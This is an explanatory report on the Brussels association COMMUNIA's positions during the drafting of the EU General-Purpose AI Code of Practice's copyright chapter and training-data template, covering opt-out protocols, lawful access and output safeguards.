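# COMMUNIA's comments on the EU AI code's copyright chapter and the training-data summary template

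## COMMUNIA, the copyright rules and the drafting of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that AI developers can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It is meant for providers of general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can do many kinds of task, such as large language models. Providers are the companies and other bodies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. One of the Code's three chapters covers what providers may copy from the web to train a model and how they should keep its output from infringing copyright. Separately from the Code, every provider must publish a summary of its training data using a form called the template.

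COMMUNIA, a Brussels-based association that defends the public domain and the rights of people who use copyrighted works, commented on both documents between September 2024 and July 2025. It agreed with rightsholders (authors, publishers, record companies and the bodies that manage their rights) that providers should honour more kinds of opt-out and disclose more about their training data, but it largely sided with AI companies in opposing limits on what models may generate. These positions follow from a view of copyright that it set out in 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act.

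### An association for users

The public domain is everything that copyright does not protect, because protection has run out or never applied. COMMUNIA lobbies and supports court cases to enlarge it. Its members are civil society organisations, academics, activists and practitioners. Teresa Nobre, who filed COMMUNIA's response to the *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* (2024), named Wikimedia Europe, the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Internet Archive as examples. The response refers to policy briefs by Open Future, a think tank that works on similar questions, for the details of its proposals.

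Copyright gives authors exclusive rights to copy a work, distribute it and communicate it to the public. Others need permission to do these things, unless an exception applies. Exceptions let critics quote, satirists write parodies or pastiches, and teachers and researchers copy within limits. COMMUNIA calls these freedoms "user rights" and ties them to freedom of expression and the right to information. It had defended them before, when the EU made online platforms answerable for what their users upload. COMMUNIA concluded from that debate that automatic filters detect works well but account poorly for context, so they block lawful quotations and parodies along with infringements.

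With AI, the users include both the developers who copy works to train a model and the people who prompt it for, say, a caricature. COMMUNIA could therefore agree with large AI companies without sharing their commercial interests.

### The exceptions for text and data mining

The United States decides many of these questions under a general fair use doctrine, while the EU has only specific exceptions. The exceptions relevant to AI training are in the EU's 2019 copyright directive and cover text and data mining (TDM). The directive defines TDM broadly as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns and correlations.

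Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, for scientific research, to copy and mine any work they have lawful access to, including anything freely available online. Rightsholders cannot opt out of this exception.

Anyone, including commercial developers, can rely on Article 4 if the work is lawfully accessible and its rightsholder has not reserved it. Under Article 4(3), a rightsholder can reserve a work (an opt-out) "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means".

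If a photographer posts pictures on an open website with a valid opt-out, a university may still mine them for research under Article 3, but a company training a commercial model needs a licence. If the photographer removes the opt-out, the company may use the pictures without asking or paying. Neither may mine pictures behind a paywall without lawful access.

The limits of both conditions in Article 4 are unsettled. The directive prescribes no format for an opt-out, which allowed a long dispute over robots.txt, a file that websites use to list the pages automated visitors may not collect. It also doesn't specify how far a developer must go to ensure that its access is lawful. In *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA argued that only the EU's Court of Justice can define "lawfully accessible", and that a code written under the AI Act should not do so.

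COMMUNIA had defended the exceptions themselves in April 2023, in *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine*. It argued that a generative model learns from works by a vast number of people, many of whom never managed their rights or have stopped doing so. Libraries and archives had already faced this problem when they tried to clear rights for mass digitisation. If developers needed consent in advance, they could not train on unmanaged works, because nobody would be there to give it. Article 4 keeps those works available but lets authors opt out, either to keep a work away from AI or to bargain for a licence.

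From this COMMUNIA drew two recommendations:

1. The EU should keep the exceptions in Articles 3 and 4, including the opt-out for commercial uses.
2. The EU should enact a robust transparency requirement for developers of generative models, so that creators can learn whether and how their works serve as training data and decide whether to opt out.

The recommendations depend on each other. An opt-out is of little use to an author who cannot tell whether anyone honours it, and if opt-outs do not work, COMMUNIA loses its main reason for calling copying without permission a fair balance. COMMUNIA therefore had good reason to ask for stricter opt-out rules in 2024 and 2025, even though it wants looser copyright.

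The paper did not address what models generate, and it assumed that a trained model stores no copies of the works it learned from. That assumption matters because the exceptions cover copying for analysis. It would be harder to defend for a model from which someone could recover whole works.

COMMUNIA's legal premise, that the text and data mining (TDM) exceptions apply to AI training, is also open to challenge. COMMUNIA could cite the Commission, which had confirmed this in answer to a parliamentary question. But the law firm Slaughter and May, in its commentary on the final Code, pointed to a European Parliament report that casts doubt on whether generative training counts as TDM. If it doesn't, commercial developers could no longer rely on Article 4, and the argument about which opt-outs they must obey would matter much less.

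### A copyright policy and a public summary

The AI Act turned parts of this framework into duties that a regulator can enforce. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and complying with opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technologies. Authors could already go to court if a developer ignored their opt-out. Now the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the rules for GPAI models, can also ask the developer what procedure it had for finding opt-outs.

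Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights, while taking due account of trade secrets. Providers must use the AI Office's template, and there was a separate dispute over how detailed its lists of websites and datasets should be.

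Signing the Code's copyright chapter, which covers Article 53(1)(c), is voluntary. Providers that sign can cite the chapter as evidence of compliance, while those that don't still need a copyright policy and must show by other means that it is adequate. Providers must use the training-data summary template, which covers Article 53(1)(d).

This difference gave AI companies more leverage over the Code than over the template. COMMUNIA observed in *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the AI Office can decide for itself what the template covers, whereas the Code's commitments can go only as far as providers are willing to sign. COMMUNIA had hoped that the Code would add public disclosures beyond those in the Act, but by the third draft it thought this less likely.

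Slaughter and May stress that whether a provider follows the Code and whether it respects copyright are separate questions. The final text does not affect the application or enforcement of copyright law, so a signatory can satisfy the AI Office and still lose a copyright case brought by an author in a national court.

### Drafts, dates and numbering

The drafting began on 30 September 2024 with a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, which then split into four working groups, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. COMMUNIA joined the group on transparency and copyright. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the text. Those for the copyright chapter were Alexander Peukert, as chair, and Céline Castets-Renard, as vice-chair (together, the chairs). Providers also had separate workshops.

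| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2024 | COMMUNIA answers the AI Office's first consultation, which covers both the Code and the template |
| 14 November 2024 | The experts publish the first draft of the Code |
| 28 November 2024 | COMMUNIA answers the first draft |
| 19 December 2024 | The AI Office publishes the second draft |
| 15 January 2025 | COMMUNIA answers the second draft |
| 17 January 2025 | The AI Office presents an outline of the template |
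| 11 March 2025 | The experts publish the third draft |
| 30 March 2025 | Comments on the third draft fall due |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code |
| 24 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the template |

The Code missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Slaughter and May attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of satisfying both AI developers and the creative industries on copyright. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a group of members of the European Parliament complained about last-minute removals concerning public transparency. They also objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on the changes.

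The chairs renumbered the copyright measures from draft to draft, so COMMUNIA's posts cite the same commitment under several numbers. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) shows how the numbering changed between the second and third drafts.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | 3, 3.1 | 2.1, 2.2 | I.2.1 | 1.1 |
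| Lawful access | no separate number | 2.4 | I.2.2 | 1.2 |
| Opt-outs | 4.1, 4.3 | 2.6, 2.7 | I.2.3 | 1.3 |
| Data from third parties | 3.2 | 2.3 | I.2.4 | deleted |
| Infringing outputs | 3.3 | 2.9, 2.10 | I.2.5 | 1.4 |

Another measure, on a contact point and complaints from rightsholders, was numbered 2.11, then I.2.6, and finally 1.5. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) refers to the final measures 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4 as I.1, I.3 and I.4, but in one place uses the old number I.2.3 for the measure on opt-outs.

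### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies that accept the whole Code and therefore its copyright chapter. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. An older copy of the page listed 28 companies. Eight of those, including Accexible and Lawise, no longer appear, and AI Studio Delta has been added.

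xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties. Meta refused to sign any of it, on the ground that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

All of them still have to obey Article 53. Its duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the museum network NEMO notes in *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*.

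The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, had come into force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Omnibus postpones the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems inside regulated products, to August 2028. It did not postpone the copyright duties. The Greek copyright office OPI, describing the position after the amendment, still lists a copyright policy and a public summary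 as mandatory for all GPAI providers. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's remit. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the office alone now supervises an AI system built on a GPAI model when the same provider developed both, as with a company's chatbot and the model behind it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in this first round the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers who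 had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. More companies received these questions than have signed the copyright chapter, so some recipients must not have signed it. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too.

The procedure for fines was still in draft in the autumn. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a version that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. By late November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, and campaigners were urging EU leaders to follow up its requests with model evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

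## Which opt-outs AI developers must obey

Every version of the Code committed signatories to using web crawlers (programs that automatically visit and copy web pages) that obey robots.txt. Until the final text, the commitment on other kinds of opt-out was weaker. COMMUNIA and rightsholders objected to this unequal treatment in every round because many authors cannot use robots.txt.

### What robots.txt cannot do

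A website's operator uses robots.txt to tell named crawlers which pages to stay out of. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, publishes the specification, RFC 9309. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. The law firm Bristows calls it an "architectural courtesy" in *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice* and mentions press reports of AI companies getting round such restrictions. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) notes that using robots.txt for opt-outs is controversial because that was not its original purpose.

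COMMUNIA described four shortcomings of robots.txt in its response to the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Only whoever controls a website can write the file, and that is often not the rightsholder. It does little for music and film, which mostly reach their audience outside the open web. It cannot handle media files embedded in a page. It also addresses crawlers by name, while authors usually care about what happens to their work after it is collected. A publisher that wants to refuse AI training has to find out which crawlers collect data for it and list each one, and a new crawler can collect freely until its name is added. A site can block all crawlers at once, but this also removes it from search engines.

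An AI developer can fully comply with robots.txt and still train on songs that a musician wanted to withhold. If she releases them through a streaming service and a video platform, the robots.txt file on her own website has no effect there, because the platforms' operators decide which crawlers to admit. If a fan uploads a song to another site, that site's operator decides. A developer may also obtain the recordings in a bulk dataset, without any crawler reading a robots.txt file.

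### What COMMUNIA wanted instead

In its September 2024 response, COMMUNIA asked that developers recognise both location-based and unit-based identifiers. A location-based identifier, such as robots.txt, applies to a website or address, while a unit-based identifier belongs to an individual work or file and applies to every copy, wherever it appears. The musician could put an opt-out in the file's metadata or register the song under a code computed from the recording. A developer would then compute the code for each file it holds and compare it with the registry.

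COMMUNIA recommended a public registry for this purpose. It also wanted only a few standardised identifiers, so that authors and developers would know which ones count.

COMMUNIA also asked for a vocabulary for opting out of specific purposes, with terms such as "no-generative-ai". The TDM exception covers far more than generative AI, and a musician might welcome the analysis of her songs for a recommendation service but refuse to help train a song generator. The code's first draft also required companies that run a search engine to ensure that blocking a crawler did not make a site harder to find, but later versions only encourage this. COMMUNIA replied that one crawler can serve several purposes and that the boundary between search and AI is unclear. It preferred to use the same vocabulary to let a site refuse training and accept search indexing in one signal.

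COMMUNIA first asked for the Code to include the same commitment to "all appropriate machine-readable means" of opting out. In its January 2025 reply to the second draft, *WG 1* (2025), it asked only for a commitment to all standardised means, including any that might emerge later. It accepted robots.txt as a minimum for the time being and suggested that the AI Office keep an up-to-date list of standards.

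### Whether an opt-out needs a standard

According to COMMUNIA, the chair responded to criticism of the second draft by saying that signatories could fully commit only to robots.txt, because it was the only opt-out method in use on a large scale. By the third draft, the chairs were arguing that the Code could require compliance only with opt-outs based on an international standard. COMMUNIA found this unconvincing because the copyright directive requires only that opt-outs be machine-readable, and the AI Act refers back to the directive.

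COMMUNIA has the better legal argument, since Article 4(3) does not mention standards. But its position is harder to defend in practice, because a company cannot program its crawlers to obey every signal that somebody might invent, and COMMUNIA itself agreed that no rival to robots.txt was in wide use. By early 2025 the disagreement was mostly about future standards. COMMUNIA wanted a new standard to bind signatories fully as soon as it existed, whereas the drafts would have required only best efforts to follow it until someone rewrote the Code.

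Rightsholders agreed with COMMUNIA. Several of their representatives criticised the focus on robots.txt at the first working group meeting, according to COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. Developers had practical reasons to prefer the chairs' focus on robots.txt. A crawler can read robots.txt before it copies anything, but it has to open a media file to find a signal inside it, and developers must build and maintain more software for each further protocol. The first draft's vague wording was also a problem for developers. It referred to "widely used industry standards", and Bristows pointed out that nobody could tell which standards these were or whether any existed, and that both sides wanted clarity.

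### From best efforts to a full commitment

The promise to follow robots.txt barely changed across the four versions, but the wording on other signals changed a lot. The table draws on the first draft, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the third draft and final chapter by Peukert and Castets-Renard.

| Version | Robots.txt | Other opt-out signals | Where the promise on other signals applies |
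|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Use only crawlers that follow it | Best efforts, in line with widely used industry standards | Content publicly available online |
| Second draft | Follow it "as a minimum measure" | The same, in proportion to the signatory's size and capacities | Content publicly available online |
| Third draft | Follow it and any later version | Best efforts, for protocols that meet stated tests | Web crawling by or for the signatory |
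| Final Code | Follow it and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable | Full commitment, for protocols that meet stated tests | Web crawling by or for the signatory |

The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025) that the third draft required developers to take account of robots.txt in every case, but to make only best efforts to do so for other protocols. A company that promises best efforts has to try, but does not guarantee the result.

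The final text, by Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, drops the phrase. Signatories now commit to "identify and comply with" another protocol if it meets either of these tests:

1. An international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it.
2. It is state of the art and technically implementable, rightsholders have widely adopted it (with allowance for differences between cultural sectors), and rightsholders, AI providers and others have generally agreed on it in discussions held with the EU's help.

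COMMUNIA wrote that the experts had "finally answered our calls", which is fair judged against its January 2025 request. If a recognised body adopts a new opt-out standard, signatories must obey it in full, with no need to amend the Code, and the text expressly mentions signals attached to individual works. The second test goes beyond what COMMUNIA had asked for by then, because protocols can qualify even if no standards body has adopted them.

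COMMUNIA got less than it requested in November 2024. The Code does nothing for an author who uses a new protocol with few other users, even if machines can easily read the signal. Because general agreement is required, AI companies also have a say in which of these opt-outs they must obey. The Code contains no vocabulary of purposes or public registry, and it does not require the AI Office to keep a list of standards. The full commitment also did not immediately cover protocols without a formal standard, because the discussions required by the second test had not begun in July 2025.

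### The Commission's list of protocols

The Commission started those discussions with a survey that ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. It planned to compile a first list of opt-out protocols from the answers and a 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office, and then to hold two workshops. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, the Commission would then publish the agreed list and review it at least every two years. The planned list is close to the one COMMUNIA had proposed. The Commission expects providers that have not signed the Code to respect the listed protocols too.

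Open Future (2026), a think tank and COMMUNIA member whose policy briefs COMMUNIA had cited, announced its reply to the survey on 21 January. The survey asked about seven protocols besides robots.txt. Open Future assessed five of them in *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026).

| Protocol | Where the opt-out sits | Open Future's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | On the website | Refers explicitly to Article 4(3), but distinguishes few purposes; mainly news publishers close to its development use it |
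| C2PA assertions | In the file's metadata | Mature and able to separate purposes, but others can strip the metadata; unsuited to web content that changes often |
| ai.txt | On the website | Apparently no longer maintained |
| Do Not Train registry | In a central register | Apparently no longer maintained |
| TDM.ai | In a register, under a code computed from the content | Survives stripping and works for many types of content, but not yet in active use |

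On this assessment, none of the five is both mature and widely used. In September 2024 COMMUNIA had itself cited ai.txt and Have I Been Trained?, the website linked to the Do Not Train registry, as examples of available identifiers. Sixteen months later both projects looked abandoned. The chairs therefore had some reason not to require companies to obey every signal in circulation. This still leaves the musician badly served, because the design that suits her best, a code computed from the recording, depends on a registry that somebody would have to build and run.

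The IETF could also provide the vocabulary of purposes that COMMUNIA wants. Open Future contributes to the IETF's working group on AI preferences, which is discussing a vocabulary for opt-outs and ways of attaching it to content. If the IETF adopts a standard from this work, the standard could bind signatories under the first test, without a separate agreement at EU level.

### Opt-outs in plain language

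The Code does not determine which opt-outs are legally valid. Measure 1.3 does not affect the right to reserve the use of a work "in any appropriate manner", so an author may have a valid opt-out that no signatory has promised to look for. How often this happens depends on what courts accept as machine-readable.

German courts considered the question when the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of images and captions for AI training. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his pictures from a photo agency's website. The site's terms of use, written in ordinary English, barred automated programs. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION under the exception for scientific research, where opt-outs have no effect. It also suggested that plain-language terms of use might be machine-readable. Bristows commented that understanding precisely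 what such text means is much harder than reading it.

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It held that LAION could also rely on the general TDM exception, because the agency's terms were not a machine-readable opt-out by the technical standards of 2021. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The ruling is based on the technology of 2021, so it does not settle whether the same terms would bind a developer that copies the picture now, when language models can easily interpret such a sentence. If they would, signatories could infringe copyright by overlooking them, because Measure 1.3 covers only robots.txt and other protocols. Relying on a few standardised signals, as COMMUNIA prefers, would reduce this risk for developers, but authors would have to learn to use them.

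### What an opt-out should achieve

None of the four versions spells out what a developer must do with a work once its owner has opted out. COMMUNIA raised this gap in November 2024 and argued that the developer should remove the work from its training datasets, or never include it, and should not train new models on it. It said this should apply to every copy of the work, including copies from places where the author had placed no opt-out. COMMUNIA's formal submission asked only for best efforts to find all the copies.

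COMMUNIA opposed any duty to make already trained models "unlearn" a work, arguing that this is not technically feasible. A developer could retrain the model from scratch without the work, but at great cost. In exchange, COMMUNIA wanted developers to announce a cut-off date for each round of training. Opt-outs made before that date would apply to that round, and later ones only to future models.

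Suppose a developer's crawler copies the musician's song in January, she opts out in March, and training begins in June. Under COMMUNIA's proposal, if the cut-off date is in May, the developer must delete the song and look for other copies before training. Under Measure 1.3, the developer has met its commitment if its crawler obeyed the opt-out signals it found in January. Copyright law determines whether the later opt-out counts.

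The case against unlearning also fits COMMUNIA's 2023 assumption that trained models store no copies of works. If so, an old model would contain nothing of the author's to delete. Courts have since found that models can contain copies, and when one does, COMMUNIA's rule would leave the copy in place for as long as the model is in use.

### Data that the signatory did not crawl

The third draft limited the opt-out measures to web crawling, which the first two drafts had not done. COMMUNIA objected within days in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (March 2025). It cited Meta's use of BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from each other's computers, to obtain large collections of books, many of them pirated. BitTorrent is not web crawling, so the promise to keep crawlers away from piracy sites would not have applied. COMMUNIA conceded that the case was extreme,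 but there are many other ways to obtain data online without a crawler. It also pointed out that Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law however they acquire the works.

The limit survived into the final Code. Measure 1.3 applies only where signatories use web crawlers or have others use them on their behalf.

Earlier versions had partly covered other data through checks on third-party datasets. The first draft asked signatories to make reasonable enquiries before signing a contract for a dataset, and encouraged them to ask how the supplier had dealt with opt-outs. COMMUNIA supported this in principle but wanted an exemption for open datasets, which anyone may use under a free licence. A developer that downloads such a dataset does not negotiate with its creators, so it cannot impose conditions on them. COMMUNIA thought the developer should instead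 find and obey the opt-outs itself.

The second draft adopted this division. For private datasets, signatories would ask the supplier for assurances and assess whether these were plausible. For public datasets, they would read the description and check random samples rather than every work. COMMUNIA welcomed the change, which it said removed its concerns.

The third draft required much less. According to Peukert and Castets-Renard, signatories would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind a dataset had followed robots.txt, for instance by looking at the supplier's website, but would not have to ask about other kinds of opt-out. At the last plenary session, the chair said the experts were considering dropping the checks because all categories of stakeholders had criticised them. The final text omits them. COMMUNIA reported the deletion without objecting to it, although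 it had approved of the second draft's version.

In place of the checks, Peukert and Castets-Renard state that copyright law, including the rules on opt-outs, still applies when signatories train on data that third parties have crawled. A university, for example, may crawl opted-out pages for research and publish what it collects as an open dataset. A company that copies the dataset to train a commercial model must respect the opt-outs, but under the Code it no longer has to look for them. The AI Office can still ask the company how its copyright policy deals with such data, because the duty in the AI Act covers more than crawling.

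## Lawful access and limits on what models may generate

COMMUNIA wanted signatories to obey more opt-outs because the directive already gives authors the right to opt out. By the same logic, it opposed giving rightsholders more control than the directive does. It objected to parts of the drafts on access to works and on output that resembles them, because those parts would have narrowed copyright exceptions without a change in the law.

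### What makes access lawful

Commercial developers may mine a work only if it is "lawfully accessible". The second draft of the Code would have required signatories to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure that they have lawful access". COMMUNIA reported that rightsholders, AI companies and civil society organisations all doubted that this was compatible with the directive, but disagreed about what was wrong with it.

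COMMUNIA thought the draft's wording demanded too much. It would have required developers to check in advance that their access to a work was lawful, whereas they can arguably satisfy the directive just by not using illegal means to access it. In its formal response, COMMUNIA warned that the requirement would raise compliance costs and expand exclusive rights at the expense of the text and data mining exceptions. It wanted the wording deleted and the definition of lawful access left to the EU's Court of Justice.

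Rightsholders thought the same wording demanded too little. Kroet's *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* reported that 15 of their organisations protested to Commissioner Virkkunen in January 2025. They argued that the directive requires lawful access itself, not just an effort to obtain it. A developer without lawful access cannot rely on the exception.

Suppose someone posts a novel without permission on an ordinary blog, and a developer's crawler copies it. On COMMUNIA's reading, the access is arguably lawful, because the crawler only opened a public page. A publisher would answer that a pirated copy is not lawfully accessible to anyone. Under the second draft, the developer would have had to look for such problems, but would still have met its commitment if a reasonable search missed the novel. Both criticisms therefore fit the wording, which could require more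 work than the law does and still excuse copying that the law forbids.

In the third draft, the chairs replaced the general promise with two specific ones. Signatories would not circumvent "effective technological measures", such as paywalls, and would make reasonable efforts to keep their crawlers off piracy sites. COMMUNIA welcomed the change, which used a term that EU copyright law already defines.

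Rightsholders were still dissatisfied. In their *Joint statement on the third draft*, the academic publishers' association STM and a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders objected that signatories could now treat two limited steps as all that lawful access requires. They said the measure covered a narrow and incomplete set of piracy sites and did not reflect how pirated content circulates online. They preferred having no Code to accepting this draft.

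The final Measure 1.2 partly answers this objection. In the third draft, the two promises were meant to "ensure" that signatories copy only lawfully accessible works. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) uses the weaker phrase "help ensure", so a signatory cannot easily argue that keeping the promises proves it copied only such works. The novel on the blog remains a problem. Because it is neither behind a barrier nor on a listed piracy site, a signatory can copy it without breaking the Code, and a court would have to decide whether the copying infringed copyright.

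### The piracy Watch List

The code's first draft encouraged signatories not to crawl websites on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. COMMUNIA objected that the list does not establish that anyone has broken the law. Stakeholders report physical markets and online services to the Commission, whose staff try to keep the information accurate but have no procedure for confirming the accusations. The list is a staff working document without legal effect, meant to encourage the operators of these markets and services to remove infringing goods and content. AI developers who used it as a blocklist could exclude a site from their training data because of an unproven accusation.

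The chairs deleted the reference in the second draft. They also narrowed the target to sites "widely known" for offering infringing content on a commercial scale and without substantial legitimate uses. COMMUNIA supported this narrowing. The third draft added that a court or public authority in the EU or the European Economic Area must have recognised the site as a source of piracy.

The final text drops the Watch List, as COMMUNIA wanted, and keeps the requirement of official recognition, but it is stricter in other ways. Signatories must exclude the recognised sites, whereas the third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to do so, and an EU website will link to the official lists. The chairs also dropped a condition that COMMUNIA had supported, that a site have no substantial legitimate uses. A site with plenty of lawful material can now be excluded if an authority has found that it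 infringes persistently, repeatedly and on a commercial scale.

### Why similar output may be lawful

Under the first draft, signatories would also take reasonable measures against the risk that a "downstream" system, meaning a product built on their model, generates infringing output. The draft encouraged them to supply a model to another company only if that company promised to prevent repeated generation of output "identical or recognisably similar to protected works".

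COMMUNIA objected that this treated similarity as infringement. Copyright does not protect an artist's style, so a picture in a living painter's style does not necessarily infringe. Two people can also create similar works independently. Even when an output does copy protected expression, an exception to copyright, such as those for parody and quotation, may allow it.

A user might ask an image generator to redraw a famous film poster with a prime minister in the hero's place, to mock a policy. She wants the same pose, layout and lettering because the joke fails if nobody recognises the poster. The result copies more than style and is not an independent creation, but it may still be lawful as a parody. If a merchant orders the same picture to sell on T-shirts, with no joke intended, the parody exception may not apply. A filter that compares the picture with the poster blocks it in both cases,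 because the resemblance is the same.

COMMUNIA went further, arguing that a user who generates a close copy for private use infringes nothing, and that copyright becomes relevant only if the user copies the output again or shares it. This is doubtful because the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and generating a close copy arguably already reproduces the work. If so, private copying is lawful only where an exception covers it.

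### Filters and the lesson of Article 17

COMMUNIA distinguished between measures in a finished system and measures in the model itself. A system can have an input filter that refuses certain prompts or an output filter that blocks certain results. Both act on a particular person's request, which may have a lawful purpose such as parody. A developer can also change the model, for example by training it to be less likely to repeat its training data. This doesn't single out a parodist's request, although it may make the request harder to fulfil.

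COMMUNIA's distrust of filters came from the earlier debate over user uploads and Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive. In September 2024, it drew on that experience to request limits on what filters may block automatically and a way for users to challenge blocks, both modelled on the best national versions of Article 17. It wanted these safeguards whenever a model's provider also runs the system and filters its output, even if the filtering is voluntary.

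By 28 November 2024, COMMUNIA was asking for the Code to contain no downstream copyright duties. This was compatible with its earlier request, which concerned filters that companies choose or have to use, because the new one opposed adding another reason to use them. But the change had a drawback, because companies can still filter voluntarily or to avoid lawsuits, and a Code that doesn't cover outputs would do nothing for parodists whose outputs are blocked.

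### Four versions of the output measure

The output measure changed more than any other part of the copyright chapter.

| Version | Technical commitment | Commitment on use | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Reasonable measures against infringing output; encouragement to avoid overfitting | Encouragement to make customers promise to prevent similar output | Small and medium-sized companies |
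| Second draft | Best efforts to prevent overfitting that leads to infringing output | Ban on infringing uses in the model's terms | None |
| Third draft | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringing output | Ban on infringing uses in the model's terms | Open-source models, from the ban only |
| Final Code | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards against output that reproduces training content in an infringing manner | Ban on infringing uses in the model's terms | Open-source models, from the ban only; their documentation must warn users instead |

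The second draft no longer required signatories to impose duties on their customers, which removed what COMMUNIA considered an indirect requirement to use output filters. It focused on overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it tends to reproduce examples instead of generalising from them. COMMUNIA still objected to the measure, which referred to infringing output that is "identical or recognisably similar" to training works, because it found it unclear whether this covered all similar output or only output that infringes. Working group participants also pointed out that some models may need this kind of overfitting for their intended use. For example, a model that helps scholars quote poems accurately has to reproduce the exact words.

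The third draft replaced overfitting with memorisation, where a model retains training content well enough to reproduce it. Peukert and Castets-Renard limited the commitment to cases in which memorisation leads a model to repeatedly produce infringing output. The commitment would not cover accidental resemblance or lawful parody. COMMUNIA said it highly appreciated the revision, although the Code still covered outputs.

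The chairs then dropped this wording too. According to COMMUNIA, the chair told the last plenary session that they were reconsidering it because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. The final measure requires safeguards to prevent models from generating outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner".

Those last words incorporate COMMUNIA's central point, because a lawful parody does not reproduce anything in an infringing manner. But signatories can choose their safeguards, and an output filter is an obvious choice for a company that offers its model through its own chatbot. The measure does not require the user protections that COMMUNIA requested in September 2024. A filter may therefore still block the parodist's picture, even though the measure is not aimed at lawful parody. COMMUNIA did not raise this risk when it described the new wording.

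The exemption for open-source models was a clearer success. COMMUNIA had explained that developers who publish a model under a free licence cannot ban particular uses, because the licence would then no longer qualify as open source. They also cannot control what others do with copies of the model. In the final Code, they only have to tell users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited. They are still bound by the commitment to technical safeguards, which is harder for them to meet with a filter because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one.

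### Does the AI Act cover outputs?

COMMUNIA also objected on legal grounds to the first two versions of the measure. It argued that Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act concerns infringement on the input side, when developers copy works for training, and that the Code therefore could not address outputs. Several AI companies and civil society organisations made a related argument at the first working group meeting. They said the article binds model providers, while an infringing output comes from a system that may belong to someone else.

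The article's wording gives this limited support. Opt-outs concern inputs, but the article mentions them only "in particular", as an example of the wider duty to comply with copyright law. Copyright law also applies when a company's chatbot reproduces a song. Rightsholders read the article in this broader way. In their joint statement, they described the Act as a means of enforcing their rights and wanted the Code to make providers "abstain from unauthorised uses of copyrighted material".

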